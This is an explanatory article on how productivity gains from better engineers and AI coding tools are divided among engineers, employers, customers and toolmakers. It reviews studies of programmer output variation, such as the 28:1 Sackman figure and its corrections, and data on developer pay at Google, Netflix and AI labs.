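# Who gains when software engineers become more productive: pay, profit and prices from the 10x engineer to AI

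## What does it mean to capture a productivity gain, and who can capture it?

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs, mostly as salaried employees of the firms that sell or use those programs. Their productivity is the amount of useful software they produce in a given time. It varies greatly between engineers, and programmers call someone who produces ten times as much as an ordinary colleague a "10x engineer". It also rises over time as the whole profession gets better tools, most recently AI systems that write code.

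When an engineer produces more, economists say that whoever ends up better off captures the gain. The engineer can capture it as higher pay, the employer as profit, the customer as a lower price, and the firm that makes the engineer's tools as a fee. The extra software does not itself determine which of them gains.

### Two problems

The older problem is the difference in productivity between engineers. In a blog post on programmers' pay, the consultant John D. Cook described the best programmers as orders of magnitude more productive than average ones, although salaries within a company usually fall in a fairly narrow range. He asked why programmers who produce ten times as much are not paid ten times as much. In *How to Make Wealth*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2004) imagined a good programmer who earned $80,000 at a large company. He estimated that this person could work twice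 the hours, do three times as much per hour, double that output without a middle manager, and triple it again by being cleverer than the job requires. Together these factors make 36, or about $3 million of work a year. Graham did not defend the exact figures. His calculation illustrates how far a salary can fall below what a person could produce, but it is a poor guide to how much engineers differ, because only the last factor concerns talent and the other three describe effort and workplace.

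The other problem is who benefits when a tool raises productivity, for example if new software made every engineer in the country 50% more productive.

An answer to one of these problems need not answer the other. Suppose two engineers earn the same salary, but Ann finishes three features a month and Ben finishes one. A tool raises each engineer's output by half, to 4.5 and 1.5 features. If the employer then raises both salaries by half, the engineers have captured the tool's gain, but Ann still earns the same as Ben for three times the work. Suppose instead that the employer pays by the feature, so Ann earns three times what Ben does, and cuts the rate per feature by a third when the tool arrives. Their pay is still proportional to their output, but neither earns more than before.

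The causes also differ. Ann's advantage is scarce, but outsiders can't easily see it, so rival employers may not know that she is worth a higher offer. When a tool is on general sale, every employer knows about it and can get it, so they all produce extra software at once, which may push down its price.

### Code, features and revenue

"Output" can mean several things, and a gain in one of them may not carry over to the next. Code written is the easiest to count and the least informative. Cook argued that good programmers are often most effective when they avoid writing code, because they see that a problem does not need solving or that somebody has already solved it. One of his readers recalled the story of Bill Atkinson, an Apple programmer who entered minus 2,000 when his managers wanted a report of lines written.

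Features shipped, meaning working changes that reach users, come closer to what an employer wants. Another reader of Cook's post argued that teams already measure this, since many give each task points for its size and add up the points each person completes. But points record how big a task looked to the team, not whether a customer will pay for the result.

Revenue is what the employer can divide, and it is the hardest of the three to trace to a person. Graham's example was a consumer gadget. Engineers make it reliable, designers make it attractive, marketers persuade people to buy it, and earlier products gave the company its reputation. Nobody can say how much of the sales each group caused. An engineer may also write twice as much code without shipping more features, because review or testing holds them up, or ship more features without bringing in more revenue. A claim that a tool makes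 engineers "50% more productive" means little for anybody's pay until it is clear whether code, features or revenue rose by 50%.

### How $130,000 can be divided

Suppose an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year and makes software that sells for $300,000. The other $100,000 pays for equipment and gives investors the return they could earn elsewhere. The employer then buys a tool for $20,000 a year, and the engineer uses it to make 50% more software, which sells for $450,000 at the old price. Subtracting the tool's $20,000 cost from the extra $150,000 in sales leaves a surplus of $130,000. The surplus is the value a productivity gain creates after the cost of the tool, and it is divided among workers, employers, customers and toolmakers.

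How much of the gain the engineer can hope to get depends on marginal product and the outside option. Marginal product is the extra revenue an employer gets from hiring one more worker, or from filling a post rather than leaving it empty. After subtracting the cost of equipment and the investors' return, the engineer's marginal product was $200,000, and the tool raises it to $330,000 if the price stays the same. The outside option is the best job or income the engineer could get by leaving. A sensible employer will pay no more than the engineer's marginal product, and the engineer will accept no less than the outside option.

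In the textbook model of a competitive labour market, rival employers bid pay up to marginal product. This outcome is the competitive benchmark. If the employer buys the tool and gives no raise, a rival with the same tool can offer the engineer $220,000 and still gain $110,000. Another can offer $250,000, and the bidding stops at $330,000, because beyond that point the engineer costs more than the post brings in.

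The table follows the $130,000 to each of the four claimants in turn, with amounts in thousands of dollars a year.

| Who captures the gain | Software sells for | Engineer's pay | Toolmaker's fee | Left to the employer | Customers save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (before the tool) | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Employer | 450 | 200 | 20 | 230 | 0 |
| Engineer | 450 | 330 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
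| Customers | 320 | 200 | 20 | 100 | 130 |
| Toolmaker | 450 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 0 |

The employer keeps the whole gain if the engineer has nowhere better to go and no competitor undercuts the product. It can also capture the gain by cutting staff. A firm with three such engineers can make as much software as before with two, saving $160,000 after paying for their tools. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists reduced employment, higher wages, lower prices, shorter working time and increased profit as possible results of higher output per worker.

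Customers get the gain when the firms that sell software compete hard and all have the tool. Each firm can undercut the others until its sales just cover the engineer, the tool and the $100,000 for equipment and investors. At that point customers pay $320,000 for software that would have cost them $450,000, about 29% less. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *AI and the Extended Workday* that when product markets are highly competitive, consumers benefit most from AI and firms have little left to share with their staff.

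In the customers' row, engineers earn their full marginal product and still capture none of the gain. Once the price of software has fallen, the engineer's larger output brings in $320,000. After the tool, the equipment and the investors' return, the engineer's marginal product is back at $200,000, which is what the engineer earns. The competitive benchmark, pay equal to marginal product, can therefore hold whether engineers capture all of the gain or none of it. It protects an engineer from an employer who pays too little, but not from a fall in the price of software. A great deal depends on how far the price falls and how much more software people then buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise makes employment and wages depend on whether demand for the output grows along with productivity.

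People forget that the toolmaker can also claim part of the gain, perhaps because its $20,000 price looks like a fixed cost rather than something it chose. In the example, the employer would be no worse off paying up to $150,000, and a toolmaker without competitors could charge close to that. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model this case, with AI as an input that a country's firms buy from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge for use, which raises the cost of each unit its customers make, or for access, which keeps some firms out of the market. If a regulator caps only one of these fees, the monopolist recovers the money through the other. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much market power the makers of AI tools have in practice.

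Economists dispute how far real labour markets fall short of the benchmark. Azar and Marinescu (2024) note in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* that their field often assumes wages equal marginal product, but that recent research has found employers with market power can pay substantially less. The U.S. Department of the Treasury estimated in 2022 that weak competition among employers lowers American wages by roughly 20%. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, rejects that figure in *Monopolies Are Not Taking a Fifth of Your Wages* (2022). It considers the attack on concentrated employers misguided and would instead address low pay by making it easier to change jobs and strengthening workers' bargaining power. Even on that view, an engineer who would find it hard to change jobs cannot count on rival employers to bid up their salary.

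### Measuring the split

Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches a given party. In the table each claimant has a pass-through of either zero or 100%, but real cases lie between. Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2016), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, surveyed studies of firms whose productivity rose for reasons specific to the firm. Typically, 10% more value added per worker (sales less the cost of bought-in inputs) raised wages by 0.5% to 1.5%. The engineer's value added rises from $300,000 to $430,000, or 43%, so at those rates pay would rise by about $4,000 to $13,000 of the $130,000 gain.

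That is a rough extrapolation from much smaller changes, and it may not apply to a tool that every firm buys. When only one firm becomes more productive, its workers' outside options stay the same, so it has little need to share the gain. Such a tool also changes what rivals can offer those workers. Even so, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimate in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that only 3–7% of Danish workers' productivity gains from AI chatbots reached their earnings.

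For a whole economy, statisticians track the labour share, the part of the value of output that goes to workers. The official American measure, which FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026) reproduces, divides labour compensation by output in current dollars. Quartz (2026) reported that the labour share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, while productivity was 2.8% higher than a year earlier. This doesn't prove that owners are capturing the gains from AI, because the figure covers a vast range of businesses and reflects everything that moves wages and profits, not only AI.

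Another limit of the measure is that the labour share can stay the same even when engineers get no raise from a tool that makes them 50% more productive. In the example, with the tool's cost subtracted from output, the engineer's labour share starts at 67%. It falls to 47% if the employer keeps the gain, rises to 77% if the engineer gets it, and stays at 67% if customers or the toolmaker take all of it.

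### The gain as free time

A fifth possible outcome is that the engineer makes the same amount of software as before in two thirds of the hours and tells no one. Sales stay at $300,000, the employer pays $20,000 for a tool that seems to do very little, and the $130,000 never appears in anyone's accounts. The engineer has captured the gain as slack in the working day.

Something like this may be common. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and, separately, how much each person now produced, taking their earlier output as 100. Recent users had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take most of the gain as leisure on the job, which makes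 sense where the employer expects a fixed amount of work. The evidence is less certain than the precise figure suggests, because people estimated their own output from memory, and careless estimates would also push the correlation towards zero.

Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found longer hours in American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. They compared occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the average workweek in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure grew by 3.75 hours relative to one at the 25th percentile. The increase was largest where a few employers dominated local hiring or where firms faced stiff competition for customers.

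The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since people would probably record an idle half hour at their desk as work in a diary. Neither finding settles the question for software engineers, because the Korean survey covers all occupations and Jiang and colleagues left the technology sector out of their main sample. Whether engineers can keep the time they save depends partly on how well their employers can see what they produce, which is also the root cause of the gap between Ann and Ben.

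## How much do software engineers differ in output?

Studies have mostly found that the faster half of programmers work about twice as fast as the slower half. Programmers commonly say that the best of them do ten times the work of the rest, and many believe that research has established it, but that figure goes back to an experiment with 12 people, designed for another purpose. The studies that found a twofold difference came later and timed far more programmers under fairer conditions.

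Software has no agreed unit of output, so nearly all of these researchers give everyone the same task and time them. Since everyone's output is the same, productivity is one divided by the hours taken, so someone who needs 5 hours is twice as productive as someone who needs 10.

### The experiment with 12 programmers

In the mid-1960s managers of computing centres were arguing about time-sharing, which let programmers work at a terminal (online) instead of handing in a job and waiting for the result (offline). Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, tested whether it saved programmers' time. They worked at the System Development Corporation, a large software contractor, and recruited 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience.

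Each person wrote and debugged two programs. Algebra had to solve equations that a user typed in, and Maze had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 maze. Six people debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. To simulate offline work, the researchers made people wait two hours for each result and counted the wait as working time. Timing started when the program had no serious format errors left and stopped when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

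Debugging went faster online, but the researchers thought the differences between people mattered more. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28:1. For Maze, the slowest took 26 hours and the fastest took 1. For writing the code, before any debugging, the ratios were 16:1 and 25:1. The researchers concluded that one poor performer could take as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and that employers could save a great deal by weeding out poor performers.

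They also warned that their studies were exploratory and that they did not know how typical the two problems were. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967), printed alongside the first published paper, Lampson called the numbers "quite unreliable" because the sample was so small and the spread so wide.

People who quoted the ratio mostly left out the warnings. *Programmer Variability*, a 1981 letter by Dickey, traces the figure from a panellist at a NATO conference in October 1968 to trade magazines and then textbooks. Most of them relied on a 1968 article that omitted the raw data, so readers could not see who had worked under which conditions. Decades later, in an extract in Slashdot's *Netflix CEO on paying sky high salaries*, the company's chief executive cites the study as a reason to pay top engineers very well and describes its subjects as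 nine trainees. Sackman and colleagues did test nine trainees in a second experiment, but the 28:1 ratio came from the 12 experienced programmers.

### What is left of 28:1

As Dickey pointed out, the programmer who took 170 hours worked offline in machine language, spelling out the computer's elementary instructions. The one who took 6 hours worked online in a high-level language, in which one statement replaces many instructions. The ratio of their times therefore combines the effects of offline waiting and programming language with the difference between the two people.

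Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, removed these effects one at a time. When he compared only people who had debugged the same program under the same conditions, the largest ratio fell to 14:1. Three of the 12 had used assembly, a notation for machine instructions, and two of those three took longest of all. Without them the ratio fell to 9.5:1.

Dickey kept only the eight programmers who already knew the high-level language and attributed a range of about 5:1 to differences between them. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, added each person's coding and debugging time together and compared people within groups of four or five who shared a task, a language and a working environment. On average, the slowest person in a group took four times as long as the fastest.

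The tenfold figure still has defenders. Steve McConnell, who heads the training firm Construx, wrote in *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* that researchers have found tenfold differences between programmers with the same experience. He also cites a finding by Norman Augustine that the top 20% of people produce about half the output, which means the average person in the top fifth produces only about four times as much as the average person in the rest.

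### Comparing halves instead of extremes

A tenfold gap between the best and worst programmers is easy to find, because the gap tends to grow with the number of people taking part. Jørgensen calculated that, in a population with a realistic spread of productivity, the gap would be about 4:1 among five randomly chosen programmers and about 9:1 among thirty. A manager with a larger staff will therefore see a bigger gap, even if the staff's productivity is no more varied.

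Prechelt suggested splitting each group into a faster and a slower half and comparing the middle person in each half, so that one very slow participant hardly affects the result. On this measure, even the famous Algebra data show a ratio of at most 3.3:1.

He then gathered results from 61 experiments, or parts of experiments, in which 614 people had done programming, testing, reviewing and similar tasks. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter usually took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Differences of more than 10:1 between individuals were rare except in tasks that involved writing whole programs, where the spread was widest.

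Most participants were computer science students, who are more alike than a company's staff, so Prechelt thought his figures might understate the differences at work. The experimenters did not always require correct solutions, and some people finished quickly by doing the job badly.

Professionals differed by a similar amount. In 1984, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had 166 developers from 35 organisations solve the same task at their own workplaces, and by Prechelt's account the ratio between the top and bottom halves was 1.9. Differences between the workplaces, which varied a great deal, may explain part of that gap. Coding Horror's *Skill Disparities in Programming* recounts that in contests the two ran between 1977 and 1986, people with ten years' experience did no better than people with two. Only those with less than six months in the language did worse.

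Jørgensen's own data are the best available on professionals. They cover 21 tasks in four sets:

- 20 Norwegian developers who each did the same 5 tasks;
- 494 people, mostly software professionals, on an American training course with 10 tasks;
- 100 developers at two Eastern European outsourcing firms with 5 short tasks;
- 16 developers who each built the same small web application, which took 41 hours on average.

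He reports that the top half were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. That number matches the average for the 16 tasks outside the Eastern European set. The average for all 21 tasks is 2.27. Either way, if everyone worked equal hours, the top half would produce about 70% of the output. A developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th.

Jørgensen also found that productivity is right-skewed: a few people are far above the middle, while the weakest are closer to it. Sackman and colleagues had described the opposite, a long tail of "horrid" programmers. Both descriptions can be true, because Jørgensen's concerns output and Sackman's concerns hours. Suppose three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours for a task. The slowest takes 4 hours more than the middle person, and the fastest only 2 hours less. In an eight-hour day they complete 4, 2 and 1 tasks,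 so the fastest is 2 tasks above the middle person and the slowest only 1 below. A client who buys one finished project therefore gains most by avoiding the slowest person, while an employer who pays a salary for fixed hours gains most by finding the fastest.

### The same person on another task

The time a programmer takes on one task may not reflect how they usually perform. Nichols (2020) argues in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* that the tenfold claim is misleading partly for this reason. He works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the 494 course participants in Jørgensen's data come from his research. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he adds that most of the differences came from a few very low performances. He thinks earlier researchers mistook variation from task to task for differences between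 people.

Because the 494 people all did the same ten tasks, the two can be separated. Jørgensen did this with a statistical model that first removes the difficulty of each task. It then divides the remaining variance, a measure of spread, between people who are consistently faster or slower and people who vary from one task to the next. The within-person share was 37%, and in the Norwegian set it was 36%. (His summary rounds this to about 30%.)

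Those shares are large enough to support Nichols's complaint, but they don't remove the gap. On the logarithmic scale Jørgensen used, the variance among the 494 was 0.22 between people and 0.13 within them, so the standard deviation was 0.59 in total and 0.47 between people alone. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, which was the best fit for nine of the ten tasks, the 90th and 10th percentiles lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. The ratio between them is then e^(2.56 × 0.59), or about 4.5, on a single task, and e^(2.56 × 0.47), or about 3.3, counting only the lasting differences between people. The same calculation for the 20 Norwegians gives 3.1 and 2.5.

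Jørgensen deducts more. He takes the full 36% off the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), lowering it from 0.55 to 0.35. But the 36% is a share of the variance, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the coefficient should fall by only about a fifth, to 0.44.

Some of the variation in an individual engineer's output reflects the kind of task rather than luck, because people are better at some kinds than others. Majors, in *In Praise of "Normal" Engineers*, says that she has known world-class engineers but none who was ten times better than everyone else in every situation. An employer who knows what each person is good at could increase output by assigning work to match.

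### One company over 12 years

Short tasks under observation may not predict how people perform in a job. The best workplace evidence Jørgensen cites is a 2012 study by Bryan, which analysed 12 years of records from almost 200 programmers working on one application at one company. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one programmer alone completed 8.3%.

This means that programmers in the top quarter completed, on average, ten times as many tasks each as the rest. It is the only figure near tenfold in this evidence that doesn't come from comparing the best with the worst. But it doesn't adjust for time worked. Some programmers did not work on the application full time, and those who stayed for many years had more time to complete tasks than those who left early. Managers may also have given some people more tasks, or smaller ones. Bryan's figures show how unevenly a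 company's work is divided, but they put only a loose upper limit on how much faster some people work.

### What a timed task leaves out

In all the experiments the researcher chose the problem, but at work that choice is part of the job. Completion times therefore don't measure how well engineers choose what to work on. ACCU's *Testing Testing 1 2* (2020) observes that a fast programmer can have zero productivity by writing programs that do nothing useful for the client.

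These comparisons also leave little room for design decisions. In *the 10x developer is not myth* (2013), a programmer compares the work to solving a crime, asks whether ten average detectives would beat one Sherlock Holmes, and argues that the best developers find solutions that would never occur to the others. The correction from 14:1 to 9.5:1 shows how a fair comparison can hide such differences. Prechelt dropped the assembly programmers because they were in effect doing a different task, but he conceded that their choice of language could count as an individual difference, and an employer would have paid for the extra hours.

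If design matters, the gap between engineers should be wider on tasks that leave more room for it, but the evidence is mixed. Prechelt found that longer tasks did not produce wider gaps, though most of his tasks took only hours. Jørgensen found wider gaps on more complex tasks. In an earlier study by Jørgensen, six carefully chosen outsourcing companies built software to the same specification, and the most productive was 18 times as productive as the least. This again compares the extremes, but the gap is large for a group of only six.

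Bad work is even harder to express as a ratio. On the hardest of the five tasks in Jørgensen's Eastern European set, only 15 of 100 developers submitted an acceptable solution. He excluded the other 85, and the top half of the remaining 15 were only 1.18 times as productive as the bottom half. This task therefore appears to show the smallest differences of the five. Coding Horror describes a similar case from 1981, in which 6 of 60 professionals could not finish a simple debugging task and the researcher left them out of the results. At work, such people stay on the payroll, and their output can be negative. If Ben's feature takes Ann two days to repair, the team would have done better without it, and Ann's output can't be expressed as a multiple of Ben's.

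Working with colleagues can widen or narrow the gap between engineers. A blog post in Communications of the ACM argues that five mediocre programmers cannot replace one very good one, even if their combined speed is the same, because they must spend time coordinating. Majors stresses that the gap narrows because everyone's code goes through the same testing and release process, which takes as long for the fastest engineer as for anyone else. Suppose that process takes five hours, Ann writes a change in one hour and Ben in four, and neither can start anything else until their change is released. Ann then needs six hours in all and Ben nine, so Ann writes code four times as fast as Ben but delivers it only 1.5 times as fast. How much such a bottleneck matters depends on the employer.

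The largest claims concern value. The same Communications of the ACM post repeats a remark by Alan Eustace of Google that the best engineers are 300 times better than the average. Someone whose idea becomes a successful product may well be worth that much to a company, but nobody has measured how much value differs across engineers. Tracing revenue to one person is as hard here as in Graham's example of the gadget.

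### Which number goes with which comparison

On a defined task, the faster half of engineers work roughly twice as fast as the slower half, and a strong engineer works roughly three to four times as fast as a weak one. The "10x" label instead compares an engineer with an ordinary colleague, and that gap is smaller. Based on Jørgensen's variances, an engineer at the 90th percentile does about twice as much as the median engineer. When he asked 74 professionals to picture a typical team of seven, they also put the most productive member at about twice the average.

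| Comparison | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest and slowest of 12, mixed languages and conditions | 28:1 | Sackman and colleagues |
| The same, with language and conditions held equal | 9.5:1 | Prechelt |
| Middle of the faster half and middle of the slower half | about 2:1 | Prechelt's 61 experiments; DeMarco and Lister |
| 90th and 10th percentile, one task | about 4:1 | Jørgensen |
| 90th and 10th percentile, lasting differences only | 2.5:1 to 3.3:1 | calculated from Jørgensen's variances |
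| 90th percentile and the middle person, one task | about 2:1 | calculated from Jørgensen's variances |
| Top quarter and everyone else, tasks completed per head over 12 years | 10:1 | Bryan |

These figures predate the general use of AI coding tools and describe work that somebody else had already specified. Engineers who choose their own problems and design whole systems probably differ more, but no study has measured how much more. For pay, the lasting differences matter most, because an employer hires a person for years of different tasks.

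## How much do they differ in pay?

An American software developer at the 90th percentile of pay earns 2.6 times as much as one at the 10th. The lasting gap in output between the 90th and 10th percentiles, calculated from Jørgensen's data, is similar, at 2.5 to 3.3 times. That doesn't show that pay closely follows output, because much of the gap in pay depends on where developers live, how senior they are and who employs them. Engineers who do the same job at the same company earn fairly similar salaries. A few people, many of them AI researchers, earn far more than any measured gap in output would suggest.

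### Pay across the United States

The newest official figures, for May 2025, are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median developer earned $135,980. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670, so pay at the 90th percentile was 1.6 times the median and 2.6 times pay at the 10th percentile.

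These figures leave out much of what large technology companies pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) Pay Terms* excludes stock bonuses, profit-sharing and year-end bonuses from the wages that employers report. An engineer with a $230,000 salary and $176,000 a year in shares is recorded as earning $230,000. The actual spread in pay is therefore wider than these figures show, mostly at the top.

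The figures also combine developers in different places, industries and career stages. Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's data, puts the median in California at $174,410, about halfway from the national median to the national 90th percentile. Pay also differs by industry, with a median of $164,550 at software publishers and $132,050 at firms that design computer systems for clients. The figures include both new graduates and people with 30 years' experience.

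Even if pay and output had the same spread, the highest-paid engineers might not be the most productive. Ben could earn $200,000 in San Francisco while Ann, who produces three times as much, earns $100,000 in Ohio. If employers had handed out the same salaries at random, the ratio of 2.6 would not change. The experiments on output gave everyone the same task, which a national pay survey cannot do.

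### The ladder inside one company

Large technology companies sort engineers into levels, and promotion brings more responsibility and pay. At Google, most engineers who join from university start at L3. InterviewPal's *Google Software Engineer Salaries* lists what engineers reported earning at each level, as of April 2026. The table gives its averages in thousands of dollars a year.

| Level | Total | Salary | Shares | Bonus |
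|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | 204 | 157 | 25 | 25 |
| L4 | 314 | 200 | 93 | 34 |
| L5 | 427 | 230 | 176 | 40 |
| L6 | 590 | 280 | 250 | 58 |
| L7 | 963 | 332 | 595 | 93 |
| L8 | 1,360 | 390 | 843 | 130 |
| L9 | 2,005 | 500 | 1,500 | 80 |

An L9 engineer earns about ten times as much as an L3 engineer. Salary only triples, so it accounts for little of the difference. The value of the shares rises 60-fold, and they grow from about an eighth of total pay at L3 to three quarters at L9.

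These numbers are rough because engineers report their own pay to InterviewPal, which sells interview preparation. The parts do not quite add up to the totals, and each level is labelled with a different speciality, such as networking at L7 and security at L9. *Google Salaries*, another InterviewPal list, gives $735,000 for L7, almost a quarter less than the first list, but its L9 figure is also about ten times its L3 figure.

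Other evidence supports the salary column. Federal filings show Google paying software engineers salaries of $109,180 to $340,000, also about a threefold range (Shibu, 2025, *Here’s How Much Google Software Engineers, Product Managers, and Data Scientists Make*). More than 12,000 of Google's American staff entered their pay for 2022 in a spreadsheet, and the median total pay across all kinds of job was $279,802 (Business Insider, *Leaked Google pay data reveals the highest salaries the tech giant pays*). That is plausible given that L4 engineers report about $314,000 four years later.

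The tenfold ratio compares people at different career stages who do different work. Someone at L9 may decide how a system used by millions of people should work, while someone at L3 builds one part of it. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to what Google would pay Ann if she did Ben's job three times as fast.

### Same level, different level, different employer

Google's job advertisements give a rough idea of how much salaries differ within one level. For a Staff engineer (L6), Google advertised a salary of $207,000 to $300,000, so the top is 1.45 times the bottom. Its advertisement for the next level up, *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Core*, gave a range of $262,000 to $365,000, a ratio of 1.39. These ranges probably overstate how much salaries differ between colleagues in one office, because Google sets them to cover new hires in all its American locations.

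Engineers also receive shares and bonuses, which managers may have more freedom to vary, so total pay within a level probably differs by more than 1.4:1. Employers assign levels partly by ability, so output should vary less within a level than across the whole profession. But the gap in output would have to shrink from about 3:1 to 1.4:1 for the salary range to match it.

Ann therefore cannot expect twice Ben's salary while they are at the same level. If she reaches L5 and he stays at L3, her total pay is 2.1 times his, but she has to wait for the promotions and then do a different job.

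She can also move to a richer employer. The Economist's *The developing divide as superstar coders are raking it in* describes an analysis of American developers with at least five years' experience who had started their jobs between early 2022 and early 2025. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, carried it out with Levels.fyi, a site that tracks pay. Median pay fell into three tiers:

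- more than $400,000 at elite AI laboratories such as OpenAI and at hedge funds such as Jane Street;
- about $300,000 at technology giants such as Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft;
- about $180,000 at most other companies.

The top tier paid at least 2.2 times as much as the bottom one. Orosz had already described three tiers of employer in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Trimodal Nature of Software Engineering Salaries in the Netherlands and Europe*, after four years as a hiring manager at Uber in Amsterdam. He reports that dozens of other hiring managers have since recognised the same tiers in their own countries.

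Companies in the top tier choose among many applicants, so their engineers may well produce more. The tiers therefore don't show that an identical engineer would earn 2.2 times as much at a different firm. But an engineer who moves up a tier earns more soon afterwards with the same skills, while one who becomes more productive at the same firm may wait years for a comparable rise.

Here are the main ratios beside the gap in output.

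| Comparison | Ratio | What differs apart from output |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 90th and 10th percentile, lasting differences | 2.5:1 to 3.3:1 | little, since everyone did the same tasks |
| US developers' wages, 90th and 10th percentile | 2.6:1 | place, seniority and employer |
| Advertised salary, top and bottom of one Google level | about 1.4:1 | place and experience |
| Total pay, one Google level and the next | 1.4:1 to 1.6:1 | seniority and type of work |
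| Total pay, Google's L9 and L3 | about 10:1 | seniority and type of work |
| Median pay, highest and lowest tier of employer | at least 2.2:1 | employer and hiring standards |

### Netflix's attempt to pay for the person

Netflix avoids this kind of ladder. It does not use set pay bands or divide up a yearly budget for raises, and it can change someone's pay at any time if the market for that person changes. Employees choose how much to take as salary and how much as stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price for ten years, even after they leave.

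Netflix pays what it calls "personal top of market". Its *The Best Work of Our Lives* explains that managers judge what a person could earn in a similar role elsewhere and what Netflix would pay to keep or replace them. The stated reason is that top performers in any job achieve many times as much as an ordinary colleague.

Reed Hastings, Netflix's co-founder, gave a fuller version of this reasoning in the article that Slashdot quotes. In the early years he had a project to finish and a fixed salary budget, with which he could hire 10 to 25 average engineers or one outstanding engineer at a much higher salary. He came to believe that the best programmer adds about 100 times the value. The 28:1 experiment cannot support numbers like these, but the argument works with a much smaller gap. If Ann does the work of three Bens, Netflix can pay her twice Ben's salary and still save one Ben's salary.

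But the policy does not oblige Netflix to pay her twice as much. It ties pay to what other employers would offer, so if they can't tell how good Ann is and would offer her only 20% more than Ben, the top of her market is only about 20% above his. Netflix does encourage staff to find out what they could earn elsewhere. Built In's *7 Leadership Lessons From Netflix CEO Reed Hastings’ New Book* recounts how Ted Sarandos, then the chief content officer, urged his staff to take recruiters' calls and report the offers, which gave Netflix a chance to beat them.

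Netflix also deals with low output differently. Managers apply a "keeper test", asking whether they would fight to keep a person who wanted to leave, and the company lets go of those who fail it. Under this system Ben loses his job instead of earning a third of Ann's pay. The remaining engineers may then differ less in output than engineers elsewhere, so Netflix can pay them all very well without large differences in pay between colleagues.

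### Who earns ten times the median?

Ten times the median developer's wage is about $1.36 million a year, almost exactly what InterviewPal lists for L8. So some engineers earn ten times the median without founding a company or becoming famous. They do it through shares; even the L9 salary of $500,000 is less than four times the median.

The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that small differences in talent can bring large differences in pay, but only if one person's work can reach a large market and customers or employers can't make up for lower quality by buying more. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applies his theory to engineers and researchers.

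Suppose Ann and Ben could each write a photo app on their own. Users would pay $10.00 a year for Ann's version and $9.90 for Ben's, and copying the app costs nothing. With 1,000 users, Ann's version brings in only $100 a year more than Ben's. With 10 million users it brings in $1 million more. If Ben would do the job for $200,000, an employer could pay Ann up to $1.2 million, six times as much, for an app that is 1% better. In general:

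Ann's highest possible pay = Ben's pay + (number of users × extra value per user)

A plumber who is 1% better than her rivals can't multiply the advantage in this way, because she has to visit every house herself.

The other condition matters just as much, because if two Bens working together could write an app as good as Ann's, no sensible employer would pay her more than $400,000, however many users there were. Epoch AI points out that scarcity matters too, since adding one more person as good as Ann is worth little if there are already many. Employers also have to compete for her. If only one company could reach those 10 million users, it could offer her slightly more than Ben earns and keep nearly all of the extra $1 million.

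Epoch AI uses the Bureau's data to compare occupations by the ratio of 90th-percentile earnings to median earnings. The ratio is 4.2 for actors, whose work can reach millions, and 1.4 for truck drivers, who can drive only one truck at a time. The Bureau's figures give a ratio of 1.6 for software developers, so by this measure the spread of their pay looks much more like truck drivers' than actors'.

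The second condition probably explains why the ratio is so low even though software is as easy to copy as a film. Most developers work in teams on software that other competent developers could also write, perhaps more slowly, and an employer can hire another one if the work falls behind. The missing shares also lower the ratio, but to bring it up to 4.2 they would have to raise the 90th percentile from $214,670 to about $571,000 with the median unchanged.

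### AI researchers

The extreme packages of 2025 and 2026 went to people who build AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the best-known researchers at leading laboratories earn more than $30 million a year, while most of their colleagues earn about $1 million. Thirty million dollars is about 220 times the median developer's wage. In mid-2025 Meta was rumoured to be offering $100 million packages to recruit from OpenAI. The Economist reports that Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, publicly denied getting a nine-figure deal. Employees commonly receive shares in stages over several years. A $100 million package spread over four years would be $25 million a year, still more than 180 times the median.

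Both of Rosen's conditions seem to hold for these people. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a few underlying models serve them all, so an improvement to one model reaches every user at once. Epoch AI argues that laboratories can't replace one excellent researcher with several good ones, because limited computing power restricts how many large experiments they can run. In its example, a laboratory has room for ten experiments at a time. An excellent researcher draws useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they draw the same insights.

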